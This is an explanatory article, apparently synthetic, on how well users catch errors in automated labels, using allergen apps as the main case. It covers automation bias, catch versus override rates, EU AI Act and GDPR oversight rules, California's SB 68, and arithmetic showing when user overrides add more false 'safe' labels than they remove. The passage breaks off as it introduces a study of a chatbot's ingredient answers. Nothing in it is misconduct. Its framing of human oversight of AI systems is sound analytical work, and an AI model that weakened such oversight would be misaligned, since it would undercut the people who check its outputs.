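# User correction of automated labels as a safeguard against high-stakes errors

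## Automated labels, overrides and the errors that matter

Many computer programs assign labels that people then act on, such as marking a prescription as safe or unsafe, a scan as normal or abnormal, or a dish as containing nuts or free of them. Users can usually change or ignore these labels, and developers and lawmakers often rely on users to correct the program's mistakes before they cause harm. This safeguard works only if users notice the mistakes. Food allergy is a hard test of it because a dish wrongly labeled safe can kill, and the person reading the label often can't tell that it is wrong.

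An *automated label* is a category that software assigns to an item and shows to a user. For example, a woman with a severe nut allergy photographs a restaurant curry, and an app labels it "no nuts". Acting against the label or replacing it with another is an *override*. If the sauce contains ground cashews and she changes the label to "contains nuts", her override is a *correction*, because it replaces a wrong label with the right one. If the curry is free of nuts and she makes the same change, it is a *wrongful override*, and she gives up a meal she could have eaten.

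*SnackSafe launches AI app for families with allergies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes SnackPro, which classifies packaged foods, restaurant meals and home cooking from a photo. The user enters the allergens to avoid and gets one of three results: "contains" in red, "may contain" in orange or "doesn't appear to contain" in green. The third wording is more careful than "no nuts", but the developer also offers the app to children who cannot yet read, and they see only the green. ServeGuard, described in *ServeGuard app helps diners communicate food allergies to restaurant staff* (Hansberger, 2026), filters a menu down to the dishes a diner can eat. It marks a dish as safe by keeping it on the list, without a written label.

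### Why the two errors differ in cost

A *false safe label* marks a dangerous item as safe, and a *false alarm* marks a safe item as dangerous. After a false alarm, the woman with the curry orders something else. A false safe label can lead to anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can close her airways and stop her circulation.

People wrongly labeled things as safe long before software did. In January 2014 Paul Wilson, who had a peanut allergy, ordered a chicken tikka masala with "no nuts" from a takeaway in Easingwold, Yorkshire. The Independent reported that the lid was marked with his request, but the kitchen had cooked the curry with a ground nut mix containing peanuts. Wilson believed the meal contained no peanut, according to YorkMix, and it killed him. A jury convicted the restaurant's owner of manslaughter.

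A single false alarm does less harm than a false safe label, but the harm adds up. Hansberger wrote of families who have stopped eating out because of allergies, and every needless warning leaves such families with fewer places and dishes to choose from. A user who meets many false alarms may also start to disregard the true ones. False alarms are also harder to discover. A reaction may reveal a false safe label, but a diner who obeys a false alarm does not eat the dish and so usually never learns that it was harmless.

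Overrides can also go in two directions. A *tightening* override changes a label from safe to dangerous, and a *loosening* one changes it from dangerous to safe. A mistaken tightening override creates a false alarm, but a mistaken loosening override creates a false safe label, which is the worst error. MenuSano, a Canadian company that sells menu-labelling software, announced in *As California's Allergen Disclosure Law Takes Effect July 1* (2026) that restaurant operators can override its automated allergen labels when they have information the system lacks. Operators often do have more information about a recipe than the software can. But an operator who wrongly loosens a label endangers every allergic customer who relies on that menu, whereas a diner who does so endangers herself. Some software therefore puts a *hard stop* on certain actions, a block that the user cannot override alone.

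### What has to go right

For an override to prevent harm, the user must look at the label, doubt it, have some evidence to check it against, check it, and change the label or her action in time. This sequence adapts a more general scheme that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In their scheme, an overseer must have information available, detect and interpret it, be able to act, and have a feasible action to take. They add that one person can be both the user of a system and its overseer, as the diner is. They also hold that oversight needs explicit assignment and training, neither of which the diner has had.

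Even a simple check may not happen when someone other than the user acts on the label. A friend may order, or a parent may glance at the label's colour and hand over the plate. A filtered menu prevents the user from checking false alarms, because it removes those dishes from the list.

Doubting a label is harder when the diner can't see the ground cashew in a brown sauce and was hoping to be told "no nuts". In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's institutions, lists the belief that a system's defects will be obvious as a flawed assumption about human oversight. It warns that flawed algorithms often produce subtle problems that even well-trained users may miss.

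The photograph gives her no more information than it gave the app, so if she doubts the label, she needs evidence from elsewhere. For packaged food, she can check the ingredient list, and some packets also carry a "free-from" label. *Food allergy and intolerance advice for consumers*, from the UK's Food Standards Agency, explains that a "free-from" label guarantees the absence of the allergen, whereas a "vegan" label does not. An app's "no nuts" label doesn't guarantee this either. In a restaurant, she can ask the staff. The agency's *Ordering allergy-safe food* advises diners to ask how staff handle the food, whether there is a chance of *cross-contact* (the accidental transfer of an allergen into a food that does not list it as an ingredient) and whether anything has changed at the last minute. ServeGuard's ingredient lists update monthly, so if a cook switches to a different nut powder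 on the second of the month, the label could stay wrong for weeks. In Wilson's case, telling evidence existed, but Wilson could not have learned it from the lid. The Law Society of Scotland's *"Reckless" restaurateur jailed for nut allergy customer's death* (2016) records that three weeks earlier, another customer with a peanut allergy had needed hospital treatment after a meal from the same owner's business.

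The diner then has to carry out the check and get a true answer, and neither is certain. Tina Daheley, a reporter for the BBC programme *Panorama*, posed as a customer with food allergies and ordered from restaurants on the delivery platform Just Eat. The Independent reported that the programme found several of them gave wrong information about allergens. A false answer is worse than none, because the diner then has two sources that agree.

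If the check does turn up cashews, she can protect herself by not eating the curry, without touching the app. Changing or reporting the label protects only other people. The small meal-planning service spuun asks users, in its *Allergen disclaimer*, to report allergen flags that are missing or look too cautious, and promises a response within 48 hours. That is a sensible way to repair a database, but it cannot help someone who is about to eat.

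Users also have little time to correct an error. Darcey, then 15, told her story in *Food safety* (2022), on the website of the law firm Leigh Day. Her family had told a London pub about her nut allergy three times, and staff reassured them before each course. She fell severely ill almost immediately after finishing a vegan chocolate ice cream. Her family had followed nearly all the official advice for diners, but her reaction was the first sign of an error.

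All six steps must succeed, so small failure rates compound. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole sequence succeeds only 53% of the time.

The diner has one advantage over most people who supervise software, a strong motive to avoid errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) derives conditions for effective oversight, which the EDPS lists as four: a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and "fitting intentions", roughly a real commitment to reducing the risk. Employees under pressure to process cases quickly may lack that commitment. The diner has it in full because her life depends on the answer, and she can always decline to eat. But that commitment doesn't give her the information she lacks.

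### Automation bias

People may not use evidence even when they have it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output, or the absence of one, despite available evidence to the contrary. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces a passage from the EU's AI Act that uses the term and describes a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system.

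The psychologist Linda Skitka, who studied the problem in flight simulations for NASA, distinguished two forms of error in her report *Automation*. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong directive or warning without checking it or despite contrary indications. Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found both errors among medical students whose prescribing software failed to give alerts or gave false ones.

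The diner in the restaurant makes an omission error if the app flags risky dishes but not the satay, and she orders it although the printed menu mentions peanut sauce. She makes a commission error if the app shows a green "no nuts" beside the satay and she orders it because of that label. The software makes the same mistake in both cases, and only the interface differs. Rejecting safe food can also be a commission error, as when she rejects a packet because of a red result although the ingredient list in her hand contains no nuts.

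A second distinction concerns what the user knows. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2026), Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx call the bias weak when a user follows the software without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it, and strong when the user has attended to that evidence and follows the software anyway. Suppose the restaurant leaves an allergen card on each table, and the card lists cashew for the curry. A diner who trusts the app and never picks up the card shows weak automation bias. One who reads "cashew" and eats the curry because she trusts the app more shows the strong kind. Skitka had used experiments to ask much the same question, whether people who commit these errors fail to seek other information or notice it and discount it. The difference matters for design because a bigger card might help the first diner but not the second,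 who has already read it.

Both kinds require that contrary evidence be accessible. For Jovchevski and colleagues, this means that a person in that role, with the expertise it calls for, could recognise the contradiction if she made the effort. Evidence that would be unreasonably hard for her to obtain does not count. A diner who eats a curry with cashews she cannot see, when there is no card and the waiter has given her a false answer, was therefore misinformed and shows no automation bias. Calling her error a bias would suggest remedies, such as training or a reminder to think twice, that could not have prevented it.

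Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a system is excessive when it exceeds what the system's actual reliability warrants, regardless of the user's confidence. This is their reply to the objection that strong automation bias is often sensible, because a person who has little confidence in her own judgment and long good experience with the software has reason to side with it. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant is creditworthy. He knows that the scoring system's data underrepresent people who earn their living from gig work, but he defers to its "high-risk" label because the system has generally served him well. They argue that if the label proves wrong, his decision was biased.

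The example is persuasive because the officer knows of a specific gap that bears on this case. Without that knowledge the reply is weaker, because someone who always follows a tool that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes be wrong, and one bad outcome does not show that she trusted it too much. The diner would have comparable knowledge if she knew that a photograph cannot show what a cook has ground into a sauce. If she knows this and the card lists cashew, it is hard to see what would justify trusting the app over the card.

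Not every case of people deferring to software is automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, cite the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters despite substantial evidence that the system was at fault. They treat the case as a notable instance of the bias, but also quote a researcher who calls it a gross failure of management. Jovchevski and colleagues would distinguish automation bias from institutional pressure, because people who follow a system when their institution punishes dissent are responding to incentives, whatever they believe about the system. They also describe the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system err reject its advice even where it outperforms them. Distrusting every green label makes an allergic diner safer, but distrusting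 every warning does not make a doctor's decisions safer.

### Why an override rate is not a catch rate

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong labels that users correct. The *override rate* is the share of all labels or alerts that users override, rightly or wrongly. The override rate is easy to calculate from computer logs and easily mistaken for the catch rate.

Suppose that two apps each label 1,000 dishes as safe or unsafe, and that each gets 20 wrong. Users of both apps change 50 labels, so the override rate is 5% in both. With the first app, 18 of the 50 changes are corrections: the catch rate is 90%, and the other 32 changes are wrongful overrides. With the second, a single change is a correction. Its catch rate is 5%, and its users have spoiled 49 right labels. (The numbers are invented.) For labels with two categories the quantities fit together like this:

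catch rate = override rate × share of overrides that are corrections ÷ share of labels that are wrong

For the first app that is 0.05 × 0.36 ÷ 0.02, or 0.9. The override rate comes from a log, but someone has to review the overrides to find out how many were justified, and check the labels that users accepted to find out how many were wrong.

Hospital researchers often take the first of those extra steps. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies of doctors who override drug warnings, and treats whether the overrides were appropriate as a separate question from how often they happened. For example, in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, reviewers went through the patient records behind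 300 overridden warnings and calculated the share of overrides that were justified. This method is valuable, but it misses false safe labels, because when the software fails to warn about a dangerous prescription, the alert log contains no entry to review.

Even the plain override rate depends on how researchers count. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes a team that at first recorded an override whenever a doctor left an order unchanged after an alert. The team then noticed that many doctors dropped the order but prescribed the same drug again later, so it began to count an identical order within 48 hours as an override too. The new definition changed the rate without any change in the doctors' behaviour.

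A high catch rate alone can also mislead. A diner who changes every "safe" label to "dangerous" catches every false safe label but can't eat anything. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat the overseer's task as signal detection, a framework from psychology that distinguishes between a person's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones and her readiness to call an output wrong. If she calls outputs wrong more readily, she corrects more errors but also overrides more correct labels. She can avoid this tradeoff only by getting better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, which in a restaurant mostly requires better information.

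### What each kind of evidence can measure

Experiments measure the catch rate most directly. Researchers deliberately insert a wrong label, called a *planted error*, and count how many participants correct it. They can also vary the display or the instructions to see whether people catch more errors. Experiments are less realistic than ordinary use because participants know they are in a study, errors may be more frequent, and missing one harms nobody.

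Hospital logs record decisions about real patients, subject to the gaps already described. When staff may overrule a risk score, records show how often they do it and in which direction. If researchers can also follow what happened to the people concerned, they can assess whether the staff improved on the score.

Tests of automated allergen labels measure how often the software is wrong, without involving users. This is the divisor missing from the formula above. Surveys of people with food allergies can show which labels they notice and how they interpret them, though what people say they do in a supermarket may differ from what they actually do. Case reports can identify the step at which a check failed, and sometimes the minute. They don't give failure rates because successful checks go unreported, such as when a diner asks the right question, gets a correct answer and orders something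 else.

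## How users can correct a label and what the law requires

Apps that let users correct a label can protect them very differently. One app might let the woman with the curry change "no nuts" to "contains nuts" on her own phone, while another only lets her message the company and wait for a reply. Developers make most of these design choices themselves because the law covers few of them.

### Forms of override

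The person best placed to change a label is usually someone who knows something the software doesn't. For an allergen label, that is rarely the diner, who mainly knows her own allergies and past reactions. A cook knows what went into the sauce, so MenuSano lets restaurant operators make the change. The meal-planning service spuun takes reports from users and answers them itself. In prescribing, the person with the extra knowledge is a professional, such as a doctor who has examined the patient. The EDPS defines a human operator as someone with the training to supervise a system and the authority to override it. A diner doesn't meet that definition because she has no training, even though she has complete authority over what she eats. A waiter in a large chain may know that the menu is wrong and have no authority to change it.

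A tool can also let anyone tighten a label but restrict who may loosen it. This is the cautious design, because wrongly loosening a label marks something unsafe as safe. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has a rule of this kind for child welfare. Software scores each report of suspected neglect, and a call screener needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss one that scores high enough. The drawback is that false warnings accumulate, as they would on a menu if any customer could add a nut warning but only head office could remove one.

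The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight, when an operator can still step in before the system's output takes effect. Many rights of review apply later. A rejected loan applicant can appeal and may still get the loan, but correcting a food label after the meal helps only later customers.

Designers can slow down overrides without forbidding them. Many hospital prescribing systems ask doctors to give a reason before they dismiss a drug warning. Reviewers can check the reason, and having to give one may make a doctor reconsider, although a doctor in a hurry can pick the first reason listed.

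A stricter safeguard is to require a second person's approval, as the EU's AI Act does for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Unlike the Allegheny rule, which makes a label harder to reject, this rule makes one harder to accept. A restaurant could copy it by having two employees confirm every "nut-free" label before it reaches the menu. If each employee independently missed one wrong label in five, both would miss only one in 25. But the second check would add almost nothing if both employees read the same outdated recipe card.

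A hard stop goes further by taking the decision away from the user. Hospital trials suggest that hard stops change what doctors prescribe but also delay treatment for patients who need the blocked drug. In a food app, a hard stop that kept users from loosening a label would do much less harm, since at worst they would usually just have to choose a different meal.

Software can also decline to choose a label. SnackPro's three results do not include "not known", which would often be the correct answer for a photograph of a brown sauce. "May contain" is a poor substitute because food packets use it for possible cross-contact, so a user couldn't tell whether the factory also handles nuts or the software failed to recognise the food. A simple rule can determine when to say "not known". If a user considers a false "safe" label 1,000 times as bad as having to ask the waiter, the app should show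 "safe" only when the probability that the dish contains the allergen is below one in 1,000, and otherwise tell her to ask.

This rule works only if the software's probabilities are accurate. The EDPS's list of flawed assumptions includes the belief that automated systems will hand unusual cases over to people. Software has to detect that a case is unusual before handing it over, and a sauce thickened with ground cashew looks like any other sauce.

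### How far a correction reaches and how long it lasts

A correction can apply to one item, to everything one user sees, or to everyone. If the woman with the curry changes the label, the app might remember the change only for tonight's meal, warn her whenever she opens that restaurant's menu, or warn all of the app's users. Limiting the correction to her leaves other allergic customers at risk, but applying it to everyone spreads her mistake if she was wrong.

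Developers can treat tightening and loosening overrides differently. A tightening override could take effect for her at once and appear to others as a provisional warning, such as "a customer reported cashew on 3 October, ask the staff". A loosening override could stay on her phone until the restaurant confirms it. Some developers may also use corrections to train the next version of the software, which makes it hard to predict which other labels a correction will affect. The software might learn that this restaurant's curry contains cashew, or that all orange curries do.

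A good log keeps both the software's label and the user's correction. It also records who made the change, when, on what evidence, and which versions of the recipe and the software were in use. If the new label replaces the old one, nobody can calculate how often the software was wrong or search for other dishes with the same mistake.

A software update can undo a user's correction. Suppose a restaurant manager notices that the pesto contains cashew and corrects its "no nuts" label. That night the software imports the menu again, recalculates every label and restores "no nuts". The manager has no reason to check again, so the error may now last longer than if he had never found it.

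The other danger is a correction that lasts too long. A kitchen stops frying in peanut oil, and the manager rightly overrides the peanut warning on the fries. A year later the kitchen switches back and someone enters the new oil. The software detects the peanut, but the old override suppresses the warning. It is therefore safest for an override that loosens a label to lapse whenever the recipe, the supplier or the software changes, because the facts that justified it may no longer hold. An override that tightens a label should stay until someone has checked the new recipe.

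Even this rule fails if nobody enters the change in the software. A cook who runs out of almond powder and uses cashew instead doesn't trigger an update. An expiry date would help a little by making someone recheck the recipe, but it can't catch a substitution made during one evening's service.

Restaurants also object to the work involved. In Chea (2025), *'Eating out is definitely really dangerous'*, Matthew Sutton of the California Restaurant Association said that replacing menus "with each ingredient shift" is impractical and expensive. The complaint is fair for printed menus, and it also gives diners a good reason to ask how old a printed allergen list is.

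### Databases that users edit

Corrections spread most widely in shared databases. Open Food Facts, a free database of packaged foods founded in France in 2012, lets anyone add or edit a product's entry. Contributors photograph packets and enter the ingredients, and software identifies the allergens. Other apps can reuse the data.

User correction is appealing because only one person needs to notice an error. Suppose each user who looks up a wrongly labeled biscuit has a 5% chance of noticing and fixing the mistake. After 50 users, there is a 92% chance that someone has fixed it. On average, though, the 20th user is the first to fix it, after 19 others have relied on the label. The calculation also assumes that users notice errors independently. If none of them can read the language on the packet, all 50 may miss the same allergen.

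Even a careful person can make a mistaken edit, which then misleads everyone who looks up the product afterwards. Manufacturers change recipes without changing the barcode. A contributor with last year's packet of biscuits sees milk listed in the database, finds none on the packet, and removes it. She has a photograph as evidence, and a second contributor with an equally old packet will agree with her. The database then wrongly labels this year's biscuits as safe for people who avoid milk.

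Missing data can do the same harm even if nobody edits the entry. An empty allergen field may mean that the product contains no allergens or that nobody has filled the field in, and an app that treats the two alike will show "safe" for both. A database can reduce these risks by dating each photograph, distinguishing "none" from "not entered", and requiring a recent packet before anyone may remove an allergen. Even with these measures, the database is no better a source than the packet itself, so shoppers can use it to draw up a shortlist but should still read the label on whatever they buy.

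### What food law asks of businesses

Food law mostly regulates the business that sells the food, regardless of what software describes it. Since December 2014, EU Regulation 1169/2011 has required businesses to tell customers which of 14 listed allergens a food contains. This covers restaurant meals as well as packaged food, although each country can decide how restaurants must give the information.

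American federal law is narrower. Mondaq's *SB68 California's Restaurant Allergen Disclosure Mandates* explains that the main allergen statute, passed in 2004, requires allergen labels on packaged food but not on meals that restaurants prepare and serve. The Food and Drug Administration recommends written notice of allergens in restaurant meals through its model Food Code, but the code has no legal force of its own, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

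California has partly closed this gap with a law, SB 68, that took effect on 1 July 2026 (Pradhan, 2026, *California's Restaurant Allergen Disclosure Requirements Are Now in Effect*). It applies to restaurant chains with 20 or more locations that share a name and sell substantially the same dishes. The statute (California Legislature, 2025, *Major food allergens*) requires these chains to give written notice of nine allergens: milk, eggs, fish, crustacean shellfish, tree nuts, wheat, peanuts, soybeans and sesame. The notice can appear beside each dish on the menu or in a digital format, such as a page opened with a QR code. A chain that chooses the digital format must also offer an alternative, such as a printed chart or booklet, for customers who can't use it. When a chain corrects the digital notice, it therefore has to correct the alternative too, or the two will conflict.

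The law exempts pushcarts and other nonmotorized food carts, temporary stalls and prepackaged foods that carry federal labels. Infobae's *California exige que restaurantes informen alérgenos en todos sus menús* (2026) reports that some limited-time specials are also exempt, although the statute's list of exemptions does not mention them. A seasonal dish without a warning may therefore not have been through the same process as the rest of the menu.

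SB 68 has two limits that matter more for someone with a severe allergy. First, a chain must disclose allergens that it "knows or reasonably should know" are ingredients, so the duty does not cover cross-contact. Fries with no listed allergen may still have been cooked in oil just used for shrimp. Second, inspectors may check compliance by confirming that the allergen statements are displayed, which does not show that they are accurate. The statute also permits other reasonable methods, so a county could in principle compare menus with recipes. Braxton Kimura, a Californian teenager with severe allergies whom Chea interviewed before the law passed, welcomed the idea but said he would still have to ask staff about cross-contamination.

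The statute's phrase "reasonably should know" could give a user's correction legal weight, even though the statute doesn't mention automated labels or overrides. If a customer tells a chain that its "nut-free" pesto contains cashew and the chain doesn't change the label, it would find it hard to argue later that it had no reason to know the label was wrong.

### The AI Act and the GDPR

Article 14 of the AI Act is the EU's most detailed rule on overriding software. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk and requires their makers, called providers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, halt the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Providers can build oversight measures into the product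 or specify them for the organisation that uses it, called the deployer.

These requirements are not yet binding. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the wording of Article 14. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in employment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or parts of them. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

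Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system's output, but it doesn't set a share of errors they must catch. The duty about automation bias is weaker still, because it requires only awareness, and a person can be aware of the bias and still show it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and that its focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. A provider can show an inspector a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, but the inspector has no agreed test of whether the paragraph made any difference.

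Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still state their case, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

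A company can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The EDPS also considers it a mistake to assume that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises the system.

Article 22 of the GDPR probably gives the diner little help. The app labels a dish and she decides what to eat, so nobody has made a decision about her the way a bank does about a borrower. The GDPR also protects her list of allergies as health data, but that protection covers how the company handles the list and doesn't give her a right to a correct label for the curry.

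### Is an allergen app high-risk?

In most cases, the AI Act probably doesn't classify an app as high-risk, even if its mistakes can kill.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is to have a use on a list of sensitive uses, which Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* describes as including employment, education, biometrics and access to services. Telling a consumer what is in a meal isn't on the list. The second is to meet two conditions under product safety law, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out. The software must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product must need an independent assessment before sale.

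Under the amended Act, a component is a "safety component" if its failure would endanger health and it belongs to a product on the Act's list, which includes toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices but not food. The draft guidelines give the example of software that improves fuel efficiency in a household gas appliance. If its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, the software is a safety component even though its purpose is to save energy. An allergen app that produces a false "no nuts" label also endangers health, and may be just as dangerous, but it is not a safety component because food is not on the list.

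Medical devices are the most likely exception. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) explains that whether software counts as a medical device depends almost entirely on what its maker claims it does. An app sold as a convenient way to read menus would probably fall outside the definition, while the same app sold to prevent allergic reactions in diagnosed patients would come much closer to meeting it. An app that met the definition would be high-risk only if it also needed assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes that medical device law requires this assessment for all but the simplest class of devices.

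These conclusions are provisional. The Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026, before the Act was amended. The companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the draft, being a consumer product is not in itself grounds for exemption.

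High-risk status would also change less for the diner than one might expect. The Act places no deployer's duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows. This exemption is sensible, because she should not be fined for poorly supervising an AI that she uses only for her own meal. But it also means that no organisation has to train her to supervise the AI or check that she can.

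### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green criticised rules of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies. Some forbid software from making decisions alone, some emphasise that officials may override the software, and some require meaningful human involvement, for instance by warning staff about automation bias.

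Green argues that all of these policies depend on people being able to judge the quality of an algorithm's output and decide when to override it. The research he reviews suggests that people do both poorly, and that explanations and warnings don't reliably help. He also argues that the policies cause harm, because agencies feel safe adopting flawed tools when an employee is supposed to catch the errors, and because the agencies and their suppliers can blame that employee when something goes wrong.

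He proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives could then review that case. Under the same rule for food, a developer who cites the edit button as a safeguard would have to show how many false "safe" labels users correct.

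*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better software may be harder to supervise, because users trust accurate systems more and are then less likely to detect their failures. The post goes too far when it claims that Article 14 doesn't acknowledge such problems. The article names automation bias, although naming the bias doesn't remove it.

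Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it also requires risk management and accuracy, among other things. Article 14 directs human oversight in particular at the risks that persist after a provider has met those requirements. If the software is already good, a human who catches even a third of the remaining errors helps. This reply is reasonable as long as nobody uses the promise of human oversight to excuse worse software, which is what Green fears.

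Another reply is that people oversee software better under some conditions than others. The EDPS recommends giving operators enough time, training and support, and auditing their work. A radiologist with time and a clear image is better placed to catch an error than a clerk with 200 files to process by Friday. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency could present evidence that its own staff oversee the software well. The disagreement is mostly about what happens without such evidence. Green would make the agency wait, whereas Article 14 requires a design that allows effective oversight but doesn't specify how to measure it.

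Other scholars defend human review for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several roles that a human can have in an automated decision. Besides correcting errors, a human can protect the dignity of the person affected, or be someone who can be held to account. A man who loses his benefits may reasonably want another person to hear him out and explain the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

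This is a good argument for human review of decisions about people, but a much weaker one for allergen labels. A waiter can treat a diner with dignity and still endanger her by wrongly confirming that the curry has no nuts. The diner does have a claim to autonomy. She should be free to reject a label because it affects her own body and what she eats, even if users never caught an error. But her right to reject the label does not show that the label is safe to rely on, and Green's argument on that question still stands.

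Another problem with the argument from accountability is what Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", an idea the EDPS cites. A human operator can take the blame and so protect the technology, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the driver. Holding the operator to account is fair only if she had the time, information and authority to act differently.

### Who answers for a missed error

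The restaurant is usually the first to be held responsible for a mislabelled restaurant meal. A violation of SB 68 can be a misdemeanor, and the statute leaves in place any existing duty to keep customers reasonably safe. In Britain, a jury convicted the restaurant owner in Paul Wilson's case of manslaughter. A restaurant that relied on labelling software might argue that it could not reasonably have known of the error, but that argument would be weak if an invoice in its kitchen listed the cashew.

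The app's developer may also be liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for injuries caused by a defective product without proving negligence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and companies can't exclude this liability in their terms of use. A disclaimer that users must check every label themselves may therefore not protect the developer, although courts can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

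It is less clear whether a wrong label is a defect in the software or merely wrong information. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that bad health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader was injured. A wrong label that a volunteer typed into a shared database seems closer to that advice, while one that software computed from a photograph seems closer to a malfunction.

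The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, and deployers to assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that lets a nurse override a risk score but gives her no time to look at it would have trouble meeting that standard, and it could not simply blame her for the failure.

The diner has no supervisory duty under the Act, but she may have to defend her own conduct if she claims compensation. If the app told her to ask the staff and she didn't, the developer will use that in its defence. The log of corrections can help her show that the company had been warned, for example if another customer had reported cashew in the same curry three weeks earlier and the company left "no nuts" on the screen.

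## The arithmetic of a user check

Letting users change labels can increase the number of dangerous items marked safe. Users may correct some of the software's false safe labels, but they may also change some of its correct warnings to safe, and each such change creates a new false safe label. A little algebra shows when the corrections outnumber the new errors.

Let *s* be the tool's sensitivity, the share of dangerous items that it flags. Let *c* be the catch rate on false safe labels, and *f* the share of true warnings that users wrongly loosen. Of *D* dangerous items, the tool flags *sD* and misses (1 − *s*)*D*. Users then correct a share *c* of the misses and loosen a share *f* of the true warnings, so the number of false safe labels becomes:

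(1 − *s*)*D* − *c*(1 − *s*)*D* + *fsD*

Overriding reduces that number only if the second term is larger than the third, which means:

*c*/*f* > *s*/(1 − *s*)

*D* cancels out, so the condition is the same for rare and common allergens. The right-hand side is the number of true warnings the tool gives for each danger it misses. If the tool flags 80 dangers in 100, it gives four true warnings for every miss, so users must be more than four times as likely to correct a miss as to loosen a true warning. If it flags 95 in 100, they must be more than 19 times as likely. The required ratio rises as the tool improves because there are fewer misses for users to correct and more true warnings they could loosen by mistake.

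Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition for AI models that revise an answer, and gives an example in which revision lowers accuracy. The language model Llama 3.2 solved 419 of 500 arithmetic problems. When it tried again with a worked solution from another model, Mistral, it fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong. With the roles reversed, Mistral started with 173 right answers, fixed 263 wrong ones and lost 10 right ones. Llama's solutions were better than Mistral's, but Mistral also had far more errors to fix and fewer right answers to lose.

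A more sensitive tool can still leave diners safer, even when user overrides add more errors to its labels. Suppose users correct 20% of misses and change 10% of correct warnings to "safe". Among 1,000 dangerous dishes, a tool with 80% sensitivity misses 200, and user changes raise that to 240. A tool with 99% sensitivity misses 10, and user changes raise that to 107. Users created 99 of those 107 false safe labels.

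The catch rate may also fall as the tool improves, because the errors that remain are the hard ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found a similar pattern when AI models reviewed their own work. The most accurate model, at 94%, corrected 16.7% of its errors, while two weaker ones corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. People checking a tool may behave differently, since they don't necessarily share its blind spots.

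Guessing *f* from *c* is also unsafe. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), a mathematical model of people working with alarms, an ideal user who knows the alarm's reliability requires a different amount of evidence after an alert than after silence. Someone could quickly dismiss warnings and still never question a green label.

### Contact allergens in psoriasis creams

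A test published in the dermatology journal JDD in August 2026 provides realistic numbers, though for creams rather than food. Researchers asked ChatGPT-4o whether each of 22 psoriasis treatments contained each of 90 contact allergens, substances that cause a rash when they touch the skin of someone sensitive to them. They then compared the 1,980 answers with the manufacturers' ingredient lists.

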